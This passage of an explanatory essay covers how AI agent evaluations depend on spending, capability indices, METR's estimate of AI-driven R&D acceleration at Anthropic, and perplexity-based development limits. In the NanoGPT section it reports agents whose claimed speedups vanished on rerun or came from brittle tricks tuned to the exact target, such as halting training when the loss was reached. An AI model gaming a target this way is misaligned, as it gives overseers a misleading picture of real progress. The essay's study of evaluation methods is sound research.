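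Slow or expensive attempts also limit an attacker. A laboratory procedure that takes a month and works 5% of the time would take 20 months on average to succeed. Retries also do little good if an agent keeps failing in the same way, as often happened in the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. An attacker can avoid some of these failures by changing the harness, as the CORE-Bench results suggest, or by using a different model.

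An unreliable agent can also work unsupervised if a program can check its work before it takes effect. With code, for instance, a company can run the agent several times and use only a version that passes. *APIFlow-Bench* reports that taking the best of five attempts hides nearly the whole gap between weaker and stronger models, but warns that agents acting on live systems can't retry without consequences. For example, a company can't take back a payment that has already reached the wrong account and been spent.

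## How does cost per task change what a score means?

Retries and longer runs cost money, so a model's score depends partly on how much its testers are willing to spend. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training tasks for other models. Kimi-K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. A useful training task must be neither too easy nor too hard. The agent could learn how hard a draft was only by trying it on another model, and 45 minutes was too short to do that and adjust the draft.

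A published score is normally one point on the curve of a model's score against spending. One point is enough where the curve is flat, because doubling the budget would barely change the result, but where the curve is steep, the score depends on the budget as well as the model. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". It let agents run for up to 32 times the usual limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that most of the gap between harnesses came from the time limit, which penalised the slower one.

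Some models also use tokens much more efficiently than others. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of analogue circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 would have been cheaper to run only if each of its tokens cost less than about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

### Metrics built on the curve

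In a July 2026 review, METR set out the metrics that evaluators can calculate from score-expenditure curves for agents and people. Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 2% for $100, 4% for $1,000 and 6% for $10,000, so every tenfold increase in spending adds two percentage points. A human programmer achieves a 1% speedup for every $1,000 spent.

| Metric | Result in this example | When it breaks down |
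|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending ($1,000) | 4% | The score is still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | None | The curve never levels off |
| Spending needed for a fixed score (4%) | $1,000 | The agent can't reach the score at any price |
| Expenditure horizon | About $5,500 | The agent beats people at every budget |
| Largest saving over hiring a person | About $3,000 | The saving keeps growing with the budget |
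| Human cost divided by agent cost (for 4%) | 4 | The ratio changes with the chosen score |

Most benchmarks report the score at fixed spending. METR's original time horizon study instead aimed to give models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. The spending needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking prices, but it captures all progress only if new models just achieve the same results more cheaply. METR doubts that this is all they do, because new models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

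The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. In the example, the agent gives better results than the programmer up to a budget of about $5,500. Someone who could switch from the agent to the programmer should do so much earlier, at about $870, because after that the next dollar buys more from the programmer. By then the agent has achieved a 3.9% speedup that would have cost about $3,900 in wages, which accounts for the $3,000 saving.

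Once agents beat people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The cost ratio can still be calculated, since an agent that does $4,000 worth of human work for $1,000 costs a quarter as much as a person. But the ratio depends on the target. For a 6% speedup, the agent in the example needs $10,000 and the programmer only $6,000.

The curve is also hard to measure. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its progress after the first day of a week-long run may not match its result in a one-day test.

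### Cost-of-pass

For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and success rate in one figure:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

If attempts are independent, an agent with a success rate of R needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed once, so its expected cost per success, or cost-of-pass, is its price per attempt divided by R. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, or $10 per success. An agent that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.11 attempts, or $6.67 per success, so it is cheaper to use despite its higher price per attempt. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass, however low its price per attempt.

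This assumes that recognising a success costs nothing. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's time, the figures become $7 / 0.2 = $35 and $11 / 0.9 = $12.22, and the more reliable agent's advantage grows. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, paying for more attempts helps little.

As with pass@k, evaluators need to calculate cost per success separately for each task. Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt, always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the others. Dividing the cost per attempt by its average success rate gives $4 per success, but half the tasks cost $2 each to solve, and the agent won't solve the rest however much evaluators spend.

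Erol and colleagues compared ten models on six tests, with a human expert available whenever that was cheaper. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the expected cost of a correct answer was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model. On two-digit addition, the reasoning model o1 cost about 350 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Those prices are now out of date, but they show that price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. The researchers also found that taking a majority vote among several answers, or having a model revise its own answer, rarely justified the extra cost.

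### What larger budgets revealed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured these curves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They also used earlier data from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models.

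On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers, and when the record of its work grew too long, it replaced the older parts with a summary.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the limit in this study. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

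| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

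Terminal-Bench's small gain of 1.3 points came with a budget increase of only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is uncertain. The researchers used only 12 problems, so it represents about 1.4 problems, and they give a margin of ±11 points.

Some of the gains also depend on having a way to check answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they were not. A user who doesn't already know the answer cannot give that feedback. Even when models got no feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

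McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to find out where newer models had improved. They measured reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate attempts), reliability (how often it succeeded on those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it needed). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on all except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four. A test with a small budget may therefore underestimate recent progress, because much of that progress comes from solving harder tasks that need more tokens.

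The result also depends on how an agent uses its token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the tokens among ten separate attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, provided someone could pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath, dividing them made little difference on average, though GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

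METR (2026) tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model to put the human effort for each further 1% reduction at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

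Agents started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. Horizons for the other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

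These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If each 1% cost people $1,000 to achieve, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160. If each 1% cost $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would rise to $14,400 and GPT-5.5's to $9,400. The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks tuned to the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached it.

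METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little to progress on this task, though people working with agents might achieve more. The Decoder notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Developers have since released still stronger models, so the horizons probably understate what agents can do now.

### Falling prices and more expensive records

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best-performing model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The paper combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks.

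Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold in a year, but setting a new record takes 100 times as many tokens. Matching the old record then costs a tenth as much as before, while setting the new one costs ten times as much as the old one did. Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software.

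| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified rests on only 13 data points and is wide enough to include no fall in cost. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much faster fall, of 9 to 900 times a year depending on the ability. That estimate tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the much longer answers of newer reasoning models.

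Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would cut the cost of the same computation by about a third each year. Developers have also learned to train smaller models that match older, larger ones, and to get the same result with fewer tokens. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

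Epoch AI thinks this trend might slow, since a model below a certain size may be unable to act as a capable general agent. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may be falling more slowly for ordinary work than for benchmark tasks.

### Abilities that a cheap test would miss

A safety test with a small budget can miss an ability that a better-funded user would find. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The higher limit also made the growth trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper.

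AISI has still used the lower limit to compare models, because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit postpones saturation and keeps differences between models measurable, but it makes the two-hour figure a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The researcher Noam Brown wants developers' safety frameworks to account for high but realistic spending. His paper *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* argues for replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute.

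Even a test that finds a dangerous ability may give false comfort if using that ability is expensive. If the cost falls by a constant factor each year, the wait until it becomes affordable is:

years = ln(cost today / affordable cost) / ln(yearly factor)

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy a complex web interface for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 after two years. If they fell fivefold a year, reaching $500 would take nearly three years. The same arithmetic would apply to a cyberattack. A developer that spends $50,000 on a test today could learn what many attackers will be able to afford in two or three years. If it spent only $500, it might not find out until attackers could already afford the attack.

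Price trends for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter most here because users can remove the models' safeguards. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in science and 4.7 in mathematics. The cost of causing harm may fall more slowly where it also requires laboratory work or physical materials, because cheaper tokens do not make those cheaper.

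### When extra spending buys little

Many scores stop rising early as the compute used per task increases. All six models in AISI's study reached a plateau on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI finds that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every release period it examined. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, so giving a weaker model much more inference compute was not enough to match the best.

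Performance can also keep rising after extra spending stops being worthwhile. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks as token use rose from 100,000 to 100 million. Their solutions kept improving, but after an early period each tenfold increase in tokens improved them less than the one before.

The researchers measured the improvement in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points, because the larger batch is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt overall. Once an agent gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, the extra tokens are better used on new attempts than on continuing the old one.

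However, a plateau applies only to a particular model and way of working. On NanoGPT, GPT-5 stopped improving early, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving after thousands of dollars of spending. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in AISI's study levelled off sooner than most of the newer ones. So a budget large enough to reveal nearly everything one model could do may be too small for its successor.

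McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a budget was large enough by looking at the end of each curve. They treat further growth as weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops letting a model complete harder tasks.

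## Can one index carry the record across a change of benchmarks?

Evaluators keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, and each replacement interrupts the record. Nobody can tell how much better Claude Opus 5 is than GPT-4 by comparing its 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU. A capability index tries to connect such results by placing all the models and tests on one scale. No model needs to have taken every test, as long as enough models have taken some of the same ones.

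### How a shared model links two tests

The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare people who answered different questions. It assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range of ability. A fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores.

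With a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 73% puts it one unit above, and 88% puts it two units above. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, have these results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero, so one can set the old test's difficulty to 0. X then has an ability of 0 and Y has an ability of 2. Y's 27% on the new test puts its ability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. Z's ability is one unit above that, at 4. X and Z never took the same test, yet Z comes out four units ahead. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for Z on the old test and about 5% for X on the new one.

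Without Y's score on the new test, the scores no longer link the two tests. Z is still one unit above the new test's difficulty, but that difficulty could be anything. The remaining scores fit perfectly whether it is 3, which would make Z far better than Y, or 0, which would make Z worse than Y.

One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes values for the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, Z would be one unit ahead of Y instead of two. Testing a second shared model can determine the slope. If X scored 5% on the new test, the slope would be about 1, but if X scored 1%, the slope would be about 1.8 and Z's ability would be 3.1. Real indices need much more overlap, because every score is noisy.

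Saturation still causes trouble. For a score s on n questions, if the difficulty and slope are known, then:

standard error of ability = 1 / (α·√(n·s(1 − s)))

On 500 questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.09 units for a model that scores 50% and 0.32 for one that scores 98%. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. Old tests therefore add little information about the best models, and an index has to rank those models mainly on the few hard tests they have taken.

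### ECI, AECI and MCI

METR's time horizon uses the same curve. Its formula from earlier becomes the one above if ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a task takes people. But METR gets the difficulty by timing people, while an index estimates it from the models' own results.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many public benchmarks in this way. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken fewer than half of the benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This scale is arbitrary, and GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch AI changed it.

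In Epoch AI's data for models released up to December 2025, the leaders were hard to tell apart:

| Model | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.0 to 152.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

The best score was rising by about 15 points a year, so the seven-point interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers nearly six months of progress. The intervals for the top two models also extend further above their scores than below them, as expected when few tests are hard enough to test them fully. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified margins and allows direct comparisons between models. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a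 record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's internal data and covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect the internal and public tests, so an AECI score is not directly comparable to an ECI score. Outsiders also can't inspect the internal tests or refit the index.

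METR also has an index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues explain how they modelled it in an appendix to their November update. An index is useful to an organisation that struggles to time people on long tasks, because item response theory can estimate a task's difficulty without human times. However, the result no longer has a unit like hours.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used AECI to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people did the work, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing figures on benchmarks, training compute,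 headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the published case. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the argument from AECI, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative.

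METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Analysts usually measure such a speed-up by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9 for AECI since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

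The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If the jump came from a one-off increase in model size, 1.63 would be a better guide to the next year than 1.9.

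METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

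A doubling of the pace of progress would mean that AI has made researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, these two matter equally and progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

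Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, which is consistent with that, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI, and Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

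### One speed-up for each company?

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress has sped up but doubts that researchers' AI assistants are the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the ECI trend by company. The best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

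So each company seems to have had one doubling, at different times. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's doubling. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling, a year later, should not have the same cause.

Public scores since then give this some support. The best ECI score rose 20 points, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. That is faster than the previous trend of 15 points a year but far from a second doubling, and Epoch AI's change of method may account for part of the difference.

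METR partly accepts this reading, since it gives other factors a role in late 2025. Why the faster pace has lasted is still in dispute. Growth in reinforcement learning can produce a temporary burst of progress. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can raise that share to 50% by increasing the amount about a hundredfold, which only doubles total compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year at the time, and still were in METR's November update, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

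OpenAI is the obvious test case because it had its reinforcement learning speed-up early. If AI assistance can double a company's pace, OpenAI's trend should now show a second break. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's internal data is evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. That would be surprising if AI had made research several times faster. However, the count alone isn't conclusive, because a shortage of computing power could also hold down the number of experiments while researchers chose better ones.

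The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's monthly spending on reinforcement learning, set beside its AECI scores. If capabilities kept rising at the new pace after that spending stopped growing unusually fast, that would count heavily against nostalgebraist's explanation. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR had access to training compute broken down by type, so much of this record exists, but it is not public. A trial in which some research teams worked without the newest models for a few months would test AI's contribution more directly.

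The speed-up is real even if nostalgebraist is right. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who attributes less of it to AI has to conclude that the same research effort now produces more progress than people had thought. That would matter later if AI systems supplied much more of the effort.

### Twice as fast on which scale?

Both sides of this dispute treat a point on the index as a fixed amount of progress. Lewis argued in August 2026, before METR published its assessment, that this is unjustified. Capability has no natural unit, so whether progress has doubled depends on the scale.

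Suppose a company's best model scores 0 on an index at the start, 10 after a year and 30 after two. The table shows the same models on two other scales, both of which put them in the same order.

| | Original index | Compressed scale | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one year | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| After two years | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| Second year's gain compared with the first | 2 times | the same | 6 times |

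The compressed scale is the logarithm of the original index, and the stretched scale doubles with every ten-point rise in the index. Progress accelerated on two of the three scales, but all three rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which scale is right.

Item response theory has this problem too. It estimates the distances between models from data, but those distances depend on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose. On every benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% count as two. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would give somewhat different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend.

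Changes in the tests are a more serious problem. Benchmark makers design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many tests released since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. This may have tilted the index towards the newer models' strengths and made progress look faster. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An index can distinguish improvements in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

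The acceleration of 2024 varies with the measure. Epoch AI found a 90% speed-up in ECI, starting in April, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon, starting in October. It found no acceleration in WeirdML, a single machine learning benchmark.

Time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes are a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

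METR's factor of two is open to the same objection. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers different analyses of AECI, but it doesn't cover every scale that would keep the models in the same order.

### What an index can do without a natural unit

An index does not need a natural unit to put models in order. In Lewis's figures, the models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores, so the overall picture hardly depends on the exact distances between scores. Some statements about pace also need only the order. If a cheap model reaches a score eight months after the leading model did, the delay is eight months on any scale that ranks the models the same way.

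An index can also make wrong predictions. In the example with X, Y and Z, it predicted that X would score about 5% on a test X had never taken. If X then scored 40%, something would be wrong with the index, whatever its units. Evaluators can run this check on real models by leaving out some scores, fitting the index to the rest and seeing how well it predicts the missing ones.

*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a stronger test because it compares an index with a measure from outside the models, the time people need to complete tasks. It estimates task difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks and finds that this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Researchers can therefore estimate human times for a new benchmark from model scores alone. The method also reproduces METR's exponential trend, with the 50% time horizon doubling about every six months.

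This only partly answers Lewis. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, in which case an exponential rise in time horizon would correspond to steady progress in ability. *BRIDGE* shows that the two measures agree after a simple conversion, which is enough for prediction, but it doesn't show which of them measures capability in equal steps.

Predictions also become less reliable as the work becomes less like the benchmarks. For instance, the ECI-based extrapolation that Naam criticised gave far longer time horizons than OpenAI's and Google's internal data. An index can also change while perplexity stays much the same, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. A high ECI score is good evidence that a model will do well on the next public benchmark in mathematics or programming, but much weaker evidence of how long it can work unaided inside a company.

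## Why did perplexity lose its place, and why was it proposed again in 2026?

Developers kept using perplexity after it dropped out of public discussion of AI progress. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff on the making of that model, released in February 2025. The staff said their internal codebase was still their best held-out text because they knew it was not on the internet, and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements on its own code and proposed using perplexity to help limit how fast the leading companies advance.

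### Why outsiders stopped quoting it

A perplexity figure depends on the text and on the tokeniser, so two companies' figures are rarely comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. One can correct for this by counting characters:

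loss per character = loss per token / average characters per token

Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 on tokens that average four characters, and another has a loss of 0.8 on tokens that average three. The second looks better per token, but the losses per character are 0.25 and 0.27, so the first model predicts the text better.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI's private code makes a good test because outsiders have never seen it, but that also means no other company can run the test. If OpenAI published the code, it would soon end up in everyone's training data.

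Customers also have little use for log-perplexity because, as Raschka points out, it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks. Someone choosing a coding agent wants to know whether it will fix the bug, and they can't tell that from a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.90.

Perplexity might have kept its place despite all this if pretraining had remained the main source of progress. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining has a correct answer to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final result was right. The article estimates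 that this difference cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Developers accepted this inefficiency because the gains on tasks were large, but pretraining loss shows none of them. The table compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. Kaplan published the figures in December 2026, and 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

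| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and Anthropic's models gained more than 10 points across three versions of Sonnet with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower.

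By early 2025, many people thought that pretraining was reaching its limits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that it "may be hitting a wall" and warned that governments were writing AI laws on the opposite assumption. OpenAI's figures show why this seemed plausible. Mowshowitz observes in *Don't Worry About the Vase* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by the end of 2026 it had fallen much further than in those three years.

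### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki's chart, published on 22 November, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each base model (the model after pretraining) on the same held-out sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% probability, while the unreleased model gave it 48%.

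Pachocki associates these seemingly small steps with large changes in ability. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He bases that range on recent progress and says he does not know what the abilities will be.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" on development, based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They could then agree on the next limit. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to look for flaws in the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly added that the proposal was not yet a specific rule and that adjusting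 for tokenisers would not be hard.

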